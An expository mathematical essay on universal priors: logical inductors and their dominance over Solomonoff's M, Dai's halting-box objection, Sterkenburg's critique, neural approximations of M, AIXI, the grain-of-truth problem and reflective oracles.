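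Similar trades explain the main properties of logical inductors. If the price of a sentence swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the prices $P_n$ on day $n$ all converge, and we write $P_\infty$ for their limits. $P_\infty$ is coherent because any lasting incoherence would allow a risk-free profit every day.

Demski's prior is also a coherent limit of computable estimates. Logical inductors add guarantees about the prices on the way to the limit. Suppose that a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, that PA cannot prove this in general, and that the program takes an enormous time on input $n$. For each $n$, PA can prove "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program. A trader could buy a share whenever the day-$n$ price of the $n$th such sentence is below 99 cents, wait for the proof, and start again. So these prices tend to 1, long before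 the search finds the proofs. By a similar argument, the sum of the day-$n$ prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" tends to 1. Kosoy found that the results on $M$ lacked this kind of relation between unproved sentences.

The second hypothesis in Garrabrant's example does no lasting damage to a logical inductor's predictions. A hypothesis in a mixture has to assign a probability to every bit, and its weight depends on how well it predicts all of them. A trader, however, can choose to trade only in the even-numbered bits. If the price of those bits kept dropping to 10 cents, that trader would make 90 cents a share each time, however well another trader did on the odd-numbered bits.

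### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all traders into one and then sets prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. On day $n$ it works as follows:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and treat each pair as a trader. If the program exceeds its limit, the trader places no order that day. Only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$.
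2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget $b$. Scale down a copy's order if it could otherwise lose more than $b$ dollars in total under some plausible assignment.
3. Multiply the order of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$, and add up all the orders.
4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars under every assignment.

A rule for adjusting prices shows why the search in step 4 succeeds. The rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the combined order buys, lowers it by the number that the order sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys only sentences priced at 1 dollar and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot gain. A program can find fractions close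 enough to these prices by trying one list after another.

This argument needs traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents, sell it at 50 cents or above, and make money whatever the price was. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must have a price in between at which it does neither.

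The combined trader gains less than $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$ dollar over all days. If some trader exploited the market, its copy with a large enough budget would too. The other copies together can lose at most 2 dollars after weighting, so the combined trader would also gain without limit, which contradicts the 1-dollar bound.

The algorithm is computable but hopelessly slow, and the authors describe it as theoretically interesting and impractical.

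### Positive probability for infinitely many axioms

If a prior gives each axiom of PA an independent probability of one half, it gives probability zero to all the axioms being true together. Logical inductors give this a positive probability.

**Uniform non-dogmatism.** Suppose a program can list the sentences $\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$, and the whole list is consistent with the theory behind the market. Then there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that $P_\infty(\varphi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for every $n$.

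The trade behind the theorem is simplest for a single sentence $\varphi$ that the theory does not refute. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends at most 1 dollar in total. If the price tended to zero, the trader would end up with infinitely many shares. Some plausible assignment always makes $\varphi$ true, and under it the value of the shares would grow without limit.

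For a list of sentences $\varphi_n$, the trader can buy its $k$th share in any $\varphi_n$ priced below $2^{-k}$. If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to zero, it would always find another share to buy. Some assignment makes all the $\varphi_n$ true and remains plausible forever, so every share would pay out under that assignment. Replacing the sharp thresholds with gradual ones makes the trader continuous.

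Let $\varphi_n$ be the conjunction of the first $n+1$ axioms of PA, and let $P_\infty$ be the limit of a logical inductor for pure logic in the language of arithmetic. By the theorem, every $\varphi_n$ has probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $P_\infty$, so the completions of PA together have weight at least $\varepsilon$. Demski's process could guarantee this only with extra vocabulary or by drawing whole theories at once.

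We can also condition this market on the axioms of PA. On day $n$, we divide the price of "$s$ and the first $n$ axioms" by the price of the first $n$ axioms, and cap the ratio at 1. The cap is needed because early prices may not yet follow the rules for "and". The market might price the axioms together with $s$ at 12 cents and the axioms alone at 1 cent, which would give a probability of 1,200 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the capped ratios form a logical inductor for PA, provided a program can list the axioms efficiently.

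### P∞ dominates M, but not the other way round

To compare $P_\infty$ with $M$, we add basic statements $b_0,b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language. The theory has no axioms about these statements, and they can stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. For a string such as 011, let $P_\infty(011)$ be the limiting price of "not $b_0$, and $b_1$, and $b_2$".

Uniform non-dogmatism gives positive weight to every computable sequence, because a program can list the sentences stating that the first $n$ bits agree with the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is a constant $C>0$ with $P_\infty(x)\ge C\,M(x)$ for every string $x$. So $P_\infty$ dominates $M$, and therefore every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

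**Strict domination.** $M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$.

The proof combines uniform non-dogmatism with the Jockusch–Soare theorem. Suppose the theory behind the market contains PA, and let $a_0,a_1,a_2,\dots$ be the sentences of arithmetic in order.

1. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "$b_i$ is true exactly when $a_i$ is, for each $i$ from 0 to $n$", written out as a finite conjunction.
2. All the $\varphi_n$ are consistent together with the theory. It has no axioms about the $b_i$, so we can take any consistent completion of it in the original language and give each $b_i$ the truth value of $a_i$.
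3. By uniform non-dogmatism, $P_\infty(\varphi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon>0$ and every $n$. The $\varphi_n$ become stronger as $n$ grows, so all of them hold together with probability at least $\varepsilon$.
4. When they all hold, the sequence $b_0b_1b_2\dots$ is a completion of PA. So for every $n$, the length-$n$ prefixes of completions have total probability at least $\varepsilon$ under $P_\infty$.
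5. If $M$ dominated $P_\infty$ with a constant $c>0$, these prefixes would have total probability at least $c\varepsilon$ under $M$ for every $n$. But their total under $M$ tends to zero, by the Jockusch–Soare theorem.

For a weaker theory, we can add the axioms of PA to the list in step 1. Depth also implies that for each $n$, $P_\infty$ exceeds $M$ on some length-$n$ prefix by at least a constant times a fixed power of $n$.

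The completions that get this weight are all false, because no limit-computable prior gives true arithmetic positive weight.

### Why this does not contradict Putnam

Putnam's argument shows that no computable measure dominates all other computable measures. $P_\infty$ does dominate them all, so it cannot be computable. The prices on any given day are computable, but they are only estimates of $P_\infty$. Since these estimates converge to $P_\infty$, it is limit-computable, like $M_{\text{norm}}$. Like every limit-computable measure, it fails to dominate some other limit-computable measures.

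We could turn $P_\infty$ into a computable prior if we knew how long to wait for each price to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can tell us this, even for theorems. Suppose that a program took a sentence $s$ and a margin $\delta$ and returned a day after which the price of $s$ stays above $1-\delta$, provided PA proves $s$. We could then decide whether PA proves any given $s$ by running two searches in parallel:

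- One looks for a proof of $s$.
- The other looks for a margin $\delta$ and a day later than the program's answer on which the price of $s$ is at most $1-\delta$.

If PA proves $s$, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If PA does not prove $s$, the limiting price is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which no program can do.

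The criterion does not constrain the prices on any single day either. A logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, because traders can make only a bounded profit from one day of bad prices.

Putnam's construction also works directly on the daily prices. For each $n$, let $D_n$ be the sentence "the price of $D_n$ on day $n$ is below 50 cents". PA proves or disproves each $D_n$, because the price is computable. The sentence is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so the day-$n$ price is always wrong by at least 50 cents. A program can print the sequence of correct answers by simulating the market. Traders cannot exploit these errors, because their trades depend continuously on prices and so are nearly the same just below 50 cents as just above it.

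## 2012–2026: Whether a predictor needs uncomputable hypotheses

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, argues that the universal prior fails to capture how we learn from experience. In Dai's example, aliens offer to sell us sealed boxes that they claim decide the halting problem. We type in any program, and the box reports whether it ever halts. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake. Many of us would start to think that the aliens might be right, which someone who reasons with $M$ could never do.

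If we put our questions in an order that a program can generate, the correct answers form a single uncomputable sequence, to which $M$ gives weight zero. Levin's Independence Postulate implies that no box can give all these answers, but Dai would still give some small credence to the aliens' claim that their box does.

A prior built from programs with a halting oracle would give this box positive probability. But it would give probability zero to a box that decides halting for those programs, so the same problem recurs at the next level. Dai had earlier suggested avoiding these levels by using descriptions in the language of set theory. A description of $l$ symbols from an alphabet of $n$ symbols would add $n^{-l}$ to the probability of the object it describes. But Tarski's theorem on truth applies to set theory as well as to arithmetic, so no description in this language picks out a device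 that decides every sentence of set theory, and the prior excludes that device. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai repeats the argument for second-order logic and asks whether $M$ might still be good enough in practice.

### Berry's paradox for priors

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a more general argument. For any prior $P$ on the whole numbers, let $x$ be the smallest number with a probability below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ (Dai used a far smaller threshold). This describes $x$ in one sentence, and Dai thinks a truly universal prior should give such a briefly describable object a higher probability.

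The description of $x$ includes the definition of $P$, so it is short only if that definition is short. The definition of $M$ is short, but no program can find $x$ from it, because $M$ is uncomputable. If only programs count as descriptions, $x$ is therefore complex and its low probability is correct.

Dai's second version, given here with smaller numbers than his, avoids the question of what counts as a description. For each $n\ge1$, let $x_n$ be the smallest number with $P(x_n)<4^{-n}$. Define a new prior $P'$ that distributes half its probability as $P$ does and, for each $n$, gives $x_n$ a share $2^{-n}$ of the other half. Then $P'(x_n)$ is at least $2^{-n-1}$, which is more than $2^{n-1}$ times $P(x_n)$. Since this factor grows without limit, $P$ does not dominate $P'$. If we can define $P$, we can also define $P'$, so no definable prior dominates all the others.

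Putnam's construction gives the same result for computable measures and for limit-computable ones. Replacing $M$ with a larger definable prior therefore cannot answer Dai's complaint, because that prior would have its own $x_n$.

### Forecasting the box's answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied to Dai that $M$ has to compete with every computable way of reasoning about the universe, but does not have to describe the universe itself. By the regret bound, a person whose forecasts about the box follow a rule that fits in 1,000 bits can get at most 1,000 bits ahead of $M$, even though the correct answers are uncomputable. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat $M$ at prediction in this sense. The bound may be large, though, if reproducing how a person thinks takes a very long program.

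$M$ can forecast the answers to halting questions far better than any person could, because it puts no limit on running time. Let question $n$ be whether $u(n)=1$. This is a halting question because a program can compute $u(n)$ and halt only if the value is 1. The correct answers form the total extension of $u$ with 0 in every gap, so $M$ loses at most 42 bits plus a constant on the first million of them, compared with a million bits for someone who gives each answer probability 1/2.

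$M$ can also learn to use answers that it cannot predict. Suppose that after each answer we run a test whose result always agrees with it. The test results then repeat earlier bits, as in the sequences that Lattimore and colleagues studied. By their theorem, the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ gives to the correct test result tends to 1, whether or not the answers follow a computable rule. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post made a similar point about real programs. The rule "if the box says a program runs forever, don't expect it to halt" is computable, so $M$ includes it among its hypotheses.

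In the discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, another post on the halting box, one participant replaced the box with a sheet of paper that the aliens claim shows the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω. We verify a few of them. The participant argued that $M$ would always give the next printed digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct, because the digits of Ω are random. This overlooks that the sheet is already part of $M$'s input. The rule that each verified digit will match the printed one is computable, and every match doubles its weight relative to the hypothesis that verified digits are coin tosses.

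Suppose the matching rule starts with $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis, and ignore all other hypotheses. After 10 matches, the chance that the next digit matches is only 50.05 per cent. After 30 matches, it is 99.95 per cent. If nobody ever verifies more than 10 digits, a person who trusted the sheet from the start will have forecast every digit better than $M$, but by less than 10 bits in total.

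### Credence in the general claim

A predictor can make good forecasts while giving probability zero to the general claim behind them. After 1,000 black ravens and no others, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next raven is black. But it gives probability zero to the claim that all ravens in an infinite sequence are black, however many black ravens we have seen. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls this the zero prior problem.

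$M$ avoids this problem with ravens, because the sequence 111… is computable and has positive weight, but it does have the problem with the box. Laplace's rule gives $N$ black ravens in a row a probability of $1/(N+1)$, so its total loss is $\log_2(N+1)$. For $N$ correct answers about $u$, the loss of $M$ is between $\log_2N$ and $\log_2N+2\log_2\log_2N$, up to constants. In both cases nearly all the forecasts are good, but the probability of an unbroken run tends to zero as the run gets longer.

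A computable person can say that the aliens' claim has, for example, a 1 per cent chance of being true, but cannot turn this into coherent forecasts of the answers. Coherent forecasts would give the first $N$ correct answers a probability of at least 1 per cent for every $N$, so the total loss on all the answers would be at most $\log_2100$, or about 6.6 bits. By the theorem on single sequences, no computable forecaster can achieve this, because the sequence of correct answers is uncomputable.

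A logical inductor gives one example of such a credence. Let the basic statement $b_n$ mean that the box answers yes to question $n$, and let $s_n$ again be the sentence of arithmetic "$u(n)=1$". The statements "$b_n$ is true exactly when $s_n$ is" are consistent with PA, and a program can list them. By uniform non-dogmatism, $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to all of them together, so it allows for the possibility that the box is always right.

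However, even if the market assigns positive probability to the box agreeing with arithmetic, it does not thereby assign a fixed positive probability to the correct answers. A completion that contains the correct verdict on every $s_n$ contains every true Π₁ sentence, so it computes a total extension of the universal partial predicate for programs with a halting oracle. The voting proof of the Jockusch–Soare theorem, carried out with that oracle, shows that $P_\infty$ gives the set of such completions weight zero. So with probability 1 under $P_\infty$, a completion on which the box agrees with every $s_n$ gives the wrong verdict on at least one $s_n$.

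### Counted errors and bets

The regret bound concerns log loss, and Dai pointed out that $M$ can do much worse by other measures. If the prediction is always the bit to which $M$ assigns the higher probability, a being with a halting oracle can use Putnam's construction to choose a sequence that makes every prediction wrong.

A predictor that always guesses 0 is right whenever $M$ guesses 1. $M$ guesses 1 infinitely often, because if it guessed 0 from some point on, every later bit would be 1, and it would eventually guess 1. The simple predictor therefore makes infinitely many correct guesses, while $M$ makes none.

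Yudkowsky replied that $M$'s probabilities would approach one half, and this follows from the regret bound. $M$ gives each correct bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step. But because $M$ dominates the uniform measure, its total loss over $n$ steps is at most $n$ bits plus a constant. The probabilities of the correct bits must therefore tend to one half.

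Dai then used the busy beaver numbers to look for a case without an opponent. Let $BB(n)$ be the largest number that any halting program of $n$ bits can print. The sequence consists of $BB(1)$ ones and a zero, $BB(2)$ ones and a zero, $BB(4)$ ones and a zero, and so on. At each step we bet on the next bit. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$ dollars, and a bet on 0 pays 1 dollar if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

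The runs of ones soon become too long for any computable strategy to predict where they end, so Dai recommended always betting on 1. Someone who follows $M$ will also bet on 0 wherever $M$ gives it a probability above $2^{-100}$. This might happen when a run reaches exactly twice the length of the previous run, because a short program could end it there. Dai concluded that the follower of $M$ would lose an unlimited amount on these failed bets.

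Dai's argument does not account for $M$ learning from these failures. From some point on, the bit at twice the previous length is always 1, and a program can identify these positions. By the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues, the probability of a 0 there tends to zero under $M_{\text{norm}}$, and $M$ never gives a 0 a higher probability than $M_{\text{norm}}$ does. The follower of $M$ therefore eventually stops making this bet. The losses would be unlimited only if other bad bets kept appearing, which Dai did not prove.

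### Reliability and optimality

Whether the box is a problem for $M$ depends on how we justify using $M$. Sterkenburg distinguishes two justifications in his 2018 dissertation and his 2026 chapter. One is reliability, which means that $M$ learns whatever pattern a computable process generates. This justification requires the world to be computable, which Dai's story gives reason to doubt. The other is optimality, which means that $M$ does nearly as well as any method we could use, whatever generates the data. This requires only that we cannot use uncomputable methods.

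Yudkowsky replies by appealing to optimality. Sterkenburg compares this approach with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that induction may fail but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

However, $M$ is not a method we could use either. If the usable methods are the computable predictors, $M$ is not one of them. Adding the lower semicomputable predictors would still exclude $M$, because its predictions are only limit-computable. Allowing all limit-computable predictors would include $M$, but also predictors that beat it by an unlimited amount on some sequences.

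$M$ belongs to the class of predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and it is optimal among them. But Sterkenburg sees no natural reason to identify this class with the methods available to us. Its members can require an endless computation for a single prediction, and stopping early by a computable rule loses the guarantee of optimality.

We could give up optimality and defend $M$ as a reliable but unusable method. Sterkenburg replies that the average over all computable measures, which Solomonoff also proposed in 1964, would then do just as well. It too learns every computable pattern, and it is a true measure, so no probability is lost. It also rests on a simpler assumption, that some computable measure generates the data.

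None of this affects the regret bound, which limits how far $M$ can fall behind any computable forecaster, including one who believes in halting boxes. It is an open question how useful the bound is to people who cannot compute $M$.

### M as an ideal

Solomonoff's answer in 1997 was that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, say that his approach may solve the problem of induction rigorously. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), which Hutter co-wrote, similarly describes Solomonoff's method as a theoretical foundation for an ideal prediction system. On this view, $M$ is like a standard of perfect rationality, which can guide people even though they will never meet it.

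Grau-Moya and colleagues approximate this ideal by considering only programs of up to $L$ bits, running each for at most $s$ steps, and cutting the output off at length $n$. The resulting probabilities are computable and rise towards those of $M$ as all three limits grow.

Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine for which it is the only predictor within the limits. So every computable predictor, even a very bad one, counts as an approximation of some version of $M$. The theory also gives no reason to prefer one version to another, although two versions may differ by any factor on a given string. The predictions of two computable approximations need not even converge as the data grow.

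A bounded approximation that averages over a finite list of predictors keeps part of the guarantee, because the regret bound still holds against each predictor on the list. But this is true of every such average, whether or not it comes from Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate $M$ amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Defenders would add that we should give simpler hypotheses more weight. Sterkenburg replies that $M$ learns every computable pattern because it dominates all its competitors, and that this holds for any positive computable weights. The theorems about $M$ therefore do not show that a preference for simplicity makes its predictions good.

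### Neural networks as approximations

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate $M$ by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. A network is given the start of an output and predicts the next symbol, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the log loss. The expected loss is lowest when the network predicts with the exact probabilities of the training distribution. If the network could represent these probabilities and training could find them, its predictions would converge to those of the bounded prior. Raising the limits would then bring the predictions closer to $M_{\text{norm}}$. Grau-Moya and colleagues call both conditions unrealistic.

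Their experiments include variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of each symbol depends on a varying number of symbols just before it. An algorithm called context tree weighting predicts these sources optimally, and the largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older type of network, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Large transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did well on other prediction tasks. These results show that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses, but nobody can measure how close a network comes to $M$, because $M$ is uncomputable.

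In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff's method more closely than other predictors do. They also hypothesize that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, approximates it during training, with the whole training corpus as the observed string. Sterkenburg's objection applies here, because these hypotheses have little content until we fix a version of $M$ and a measure of closeness.

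In related work reported in 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function of 0/1 inputs it computed. Simple functions came up much more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is an estimate of complexity from a standard compression algorithm. The researchers saw a similarity to Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting as a fact about this kind of network and this kind of compression, but does not think the optimality of $M$ helps to explain why such networks predict well.

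Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the guarantee survives when a predictor is only nearly right. Let $\xi$ be an average over measures, and let $\rho$ be a predictor whose expected total log loss is at most $\eta$ bits higher than that of $\xi$ when $\xi$ generates the data. If a measure with weight $w$ generates the data instead, the expected sum of the squared errors of $\rho$ is at most about

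$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The term $\eta/w$ can be very large. For $w=2^{-20}$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is about 11,500, compared with about 14 for $\xi$ itself. Li and Teng prove that an error of order $\eta/w$ can occur. For example, a predictor could match $\xi$ except along one sequence, where it predicts 50 per cent for 10,000 steps after a prefix that has probability one in a million under $\xi$. When $\xi$ generates the data, this change adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss, because the prefix is so rare. But if the data are this sequence, and $\xi$ would have predicted it correctly, each changed prediction adds one half to the sum of squared errors, for a total of 5,000.

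If we average over all the measures according to their weights, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. They also prove that if the mix of tasks changes but no measure has more than $C$ times its original weight, the error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. This supports adding training data for important but rare tasks.

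Putnam's argument limits how far these results can apply to real networks. If $\xi$ is the average over all computable measures and $\eta$ is finite, the first bound gives $\rho$ a finite total error on every computable sequence, so $\rho$ learns all of them. No computable predictor can do that, and a trained network is a computable predictor, so its expected extra loss relative to this $\xi$ eventually exceeds any finite $\eta$ as the sequences get longer. Legg's lower bound also implies that the network never learns to predict some computable sequence that is not much more complex than the network's own code and parameters.

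## 2000–2026: Agents built on universal priors

The regret bound for $M$ assumes that predictions don't affect the data, but an agent's actions change what it observes next. In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to agents by defining AIXI, which maximises its expected reward under a mixture of environments.

AIXI acts in rounds. In round $t$ it takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. An environment gives each percept a probability, depending on the history $h$ of earlier rounds and the latest action. AIXI's prior $\xi$ is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable environments. The value of a history is the highest expected reward from that point on:

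$$V(h)=\max_a V(ha),\qquad V(ha)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r+V(hae)\bigr).$$

The discount factors $\gamma_t$ have a finite total, which keeps the expected reward finite. AIXI takes an action with the highest $V(ha)$.

This calculation includes the value of information. Suppose that lever A always pays 0.6, and that lever B either always pays 1, with probability 1/4, or always pays 0, with probability 3/4. With 10 undiscounted rounds left, pulling A throughout earns 6. Trying B first earns 10 if B pays 1 and $9\times0.6=5.4$ if it pays 0, for an average of 6.55. With only two rounds left, trying B first earns an average of 0.95 and pulling A earns 1.2, so AIXI pulls A.

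The choice of prior matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. Two versions of $M$ differ in total log loss by at most a constant, but a bad prior can stop an agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows this with a dogmatic prior, which gives a high probability to environments where any departure from a certain policy leads to reward 0 forever. If that probability is 99 per cent, the expected reward from departing is at most 1 per cent of the maximum. An agent that gets 30 per cent of the maximum by following the policy therefore never departs from it, and never learns whether departing would lead to reward 0.

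### Ties and missing probability

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI is not limit-computable, although an agent whose expected reward is within any fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best possible can be. The difference comes from ties between actions. A program can produce estimates that converge to the values of two actions, and these eventually show which value is higher unless the two are equal. In a tie, the lead may keep changing forever, so that a program choosing the action with the higher estimate never settles. A program that switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin does settle, because the estimates eventually move by less than that margin.

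The values also depend on how we treat the probability that a semimeasure loses. The formula for $V$ adds nothing for it, so in effect the agent receives no further reward, though the rewards it has already received still count. One interpretation is that the environment has ended and the agent is dead. If we counted rewards only from interactions that never end, we would need weights like $\overline M$, which even a halting oracle cannot compute in general.

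Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider another interpretation, in which the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent can then assume the worst possible outcome for that part. The two interpretations agree when the worst reward is 0 but can disagree otherwise:

| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
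| Outcomes | 0.5 for certain | 0.6 with probability 0.8, the rest missing |
| Value with rewards from 0 to 1, either interpretation | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Value after subtracting 1 from all rewards, death counted as 0 | −0.5 | −0.32 |
| Value after subtracting 1 from all rewards, worst case assumed | −0.5 | −0.52 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward should not affect which action is better. But if death counts as 0, the subtraction makes dying more attractive than any life, so the agent switches to the risky action. Under the worst-case rule, the agent keeps its original preference.

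### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI can learn any computable opponent's behaviour from the moves it sees, because that opponent is part of an environment in its class. But no environment in the class contains a second AIXI, because such an environment would have to compute AIXI's actions, which are not even limit-computable.

A larger class does not solve this by itself. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin every round. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players use a prior to predict each other, choose the side they consider most likely to win the current round, and always break ties the same way.

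1. If player 1's prior gives positive weight to player 2's strategy, player 1's total log loss on player 2's moves is finite.
2. Whenever player 1 loses a round, it gave player 2's move a probability of at most one half, which costs at least 1 bit. So player 1 loses only finitely many rounds.
3. By the same argument, if player 2's prior gives positive weight to player 1's strategy, player 2 loses only finitely many rounds.
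4. Every round has a loser, so at least one player gives the other's strategy weight zero.

A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies the other players actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 and proved that Bayesian players who meet it in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

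Some small classes of strategies contain each player's best response to their beliefs about the other players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells an example from Kalai and Lehrer that uses this game. Each strategy in the example's class cooperates until a set round or until someone defects, and then defects forever. After the first defection, everyone expects defection forever, so defecting forever is the best response. Each player's best strategy is in the class, whatever they believe about the other's set round.

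Leike and colleagues note that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. For example, a player who thinks the opponent may be using tit for tat might cooperate after a mutual defection to see whether cooperation resumes, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

### Oracles that may randomise

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to let players reason about one another without endless simulation. We give the oracle a coin-tossing machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and ask whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$. The machine may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

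Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 when $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 when $p$ is above 0.7. Wyeth and colleagues also require a single switching point $q$ between these limits, and allow random answers only at $p=q$. We can treat $q$ as the machine's completed probability of outputting 1. If $q=0.6$, the oracle has divided the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. The value of $q$ is the same for every machine that queries the oracle, and each can find it to any accuracy by trying different values of $p$.

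Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 with probability above one half, the machine would be more likely to output 0, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which is a contradiction. Answering 1 with probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction, because the oracle would then have to answer 1 every time. A consistent oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability exactly one half.

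A fixed-point argument shows that consistent answers exist for all machines at once. We start with a candidate that lists an answer probability for every question and an output probability for every state of every machine, then define its permitted revisions:

- The revised answer to a question is 1 if the candidate's output probability is above $p$, and 0 if it is below. At equality, any answer probability is permitted.
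- The revised output probability of a state about to toss a coin is the average of the candidate's values for the two states that may follow.
- If the state is about to consult the oracle, the average uses the candidate's answer probabilities as weights.

Each candidate's set of permitted revisions is nonempty, closed, and convex, and it varies with the candidate as Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires. So some candidate is one of its own permitted revisions, and its answer probabilities define a reflective oracle. Permitting every answer probability at equality keeps the sets convex where a definite answer would jump from 0 to 1.

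This argument does not produce an oracle, but Leike and colleagues found a search that produces one in the limit. At stage $k$, the search considers only the first $k$ questions, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines for $k$ steps to check whether these answers break the rules, then tries to extend them to stage $k+1$ and backtracks if it can't. The search revises each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge, and some reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable.

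### A predictor inside its own class

The problem with $M$ recurs for programs with an ordinary oracle. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that for any oracle with definite answers, the best mixture over programs with that oracle makes predictions those programs can't compute.

With a reflective oracle $O$, the class consists of the measures that we get by completing the outputs of all machines with access to $O$. Wyeth and colleagues construct a member that dominates the whole class. The predictions of a mixture like $M$ are quotients, which a machine cannot in general approximate from below. Their machine $Q$ avoids this by using its own completed probabilities $\overline Q$ in the denominator. After the string $x$, it outputs the bit $b$ with probability

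$$\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb)}{\overline Q(x)}.$$

The oracle supplies $\overline Q(x)$ to any accuracy without running $Q$, so $Q$ only has to approximate the numerator from below and sample the next symbol with the resulting probabilities. Completing the outputs can only raise these probabilities. Multiplying them along a string then gives $\overline Q(x)\ge\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every $x$, so $\overline Q$ dominates every measure in the class. It is also in the class itself. We call such a predictor $\xi^O$. The same construction with $M(xb)$ as the numerator gives a measure in the class that dominates $M$, so $\xi^O$ dominates $M$ too.

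Putnam's construction no longer works against $\xi^O$. A machine can ask the oracle whether $\xi^O$ gives the next bit a higher probability of being 1, and print the opposite bit. Its output then has probability at most $2^{-n}$ under $\xi^O$ after $n$ bits. Because the machine belongs to the class, $\xi^O$ dominates its measure with some constant $c$. The machine must therefore give every string of length $n$ a probability of at most $2^{-n}/c$, which requires at least $n-\log_2(1/c)$ bits of randomness. It gets at most 1 bit of randomness per step, and only when $\xi^O$ predicts exactly one half and the oracle answers at random. So the expected number of steps at which $\xi^O$ predicts anything else is at most $\log_2(1/c)$. If the machine has a 1,000-bit description and $c=2^{-1000}$, this expected number is at most 1,000 over the whole infinite run.

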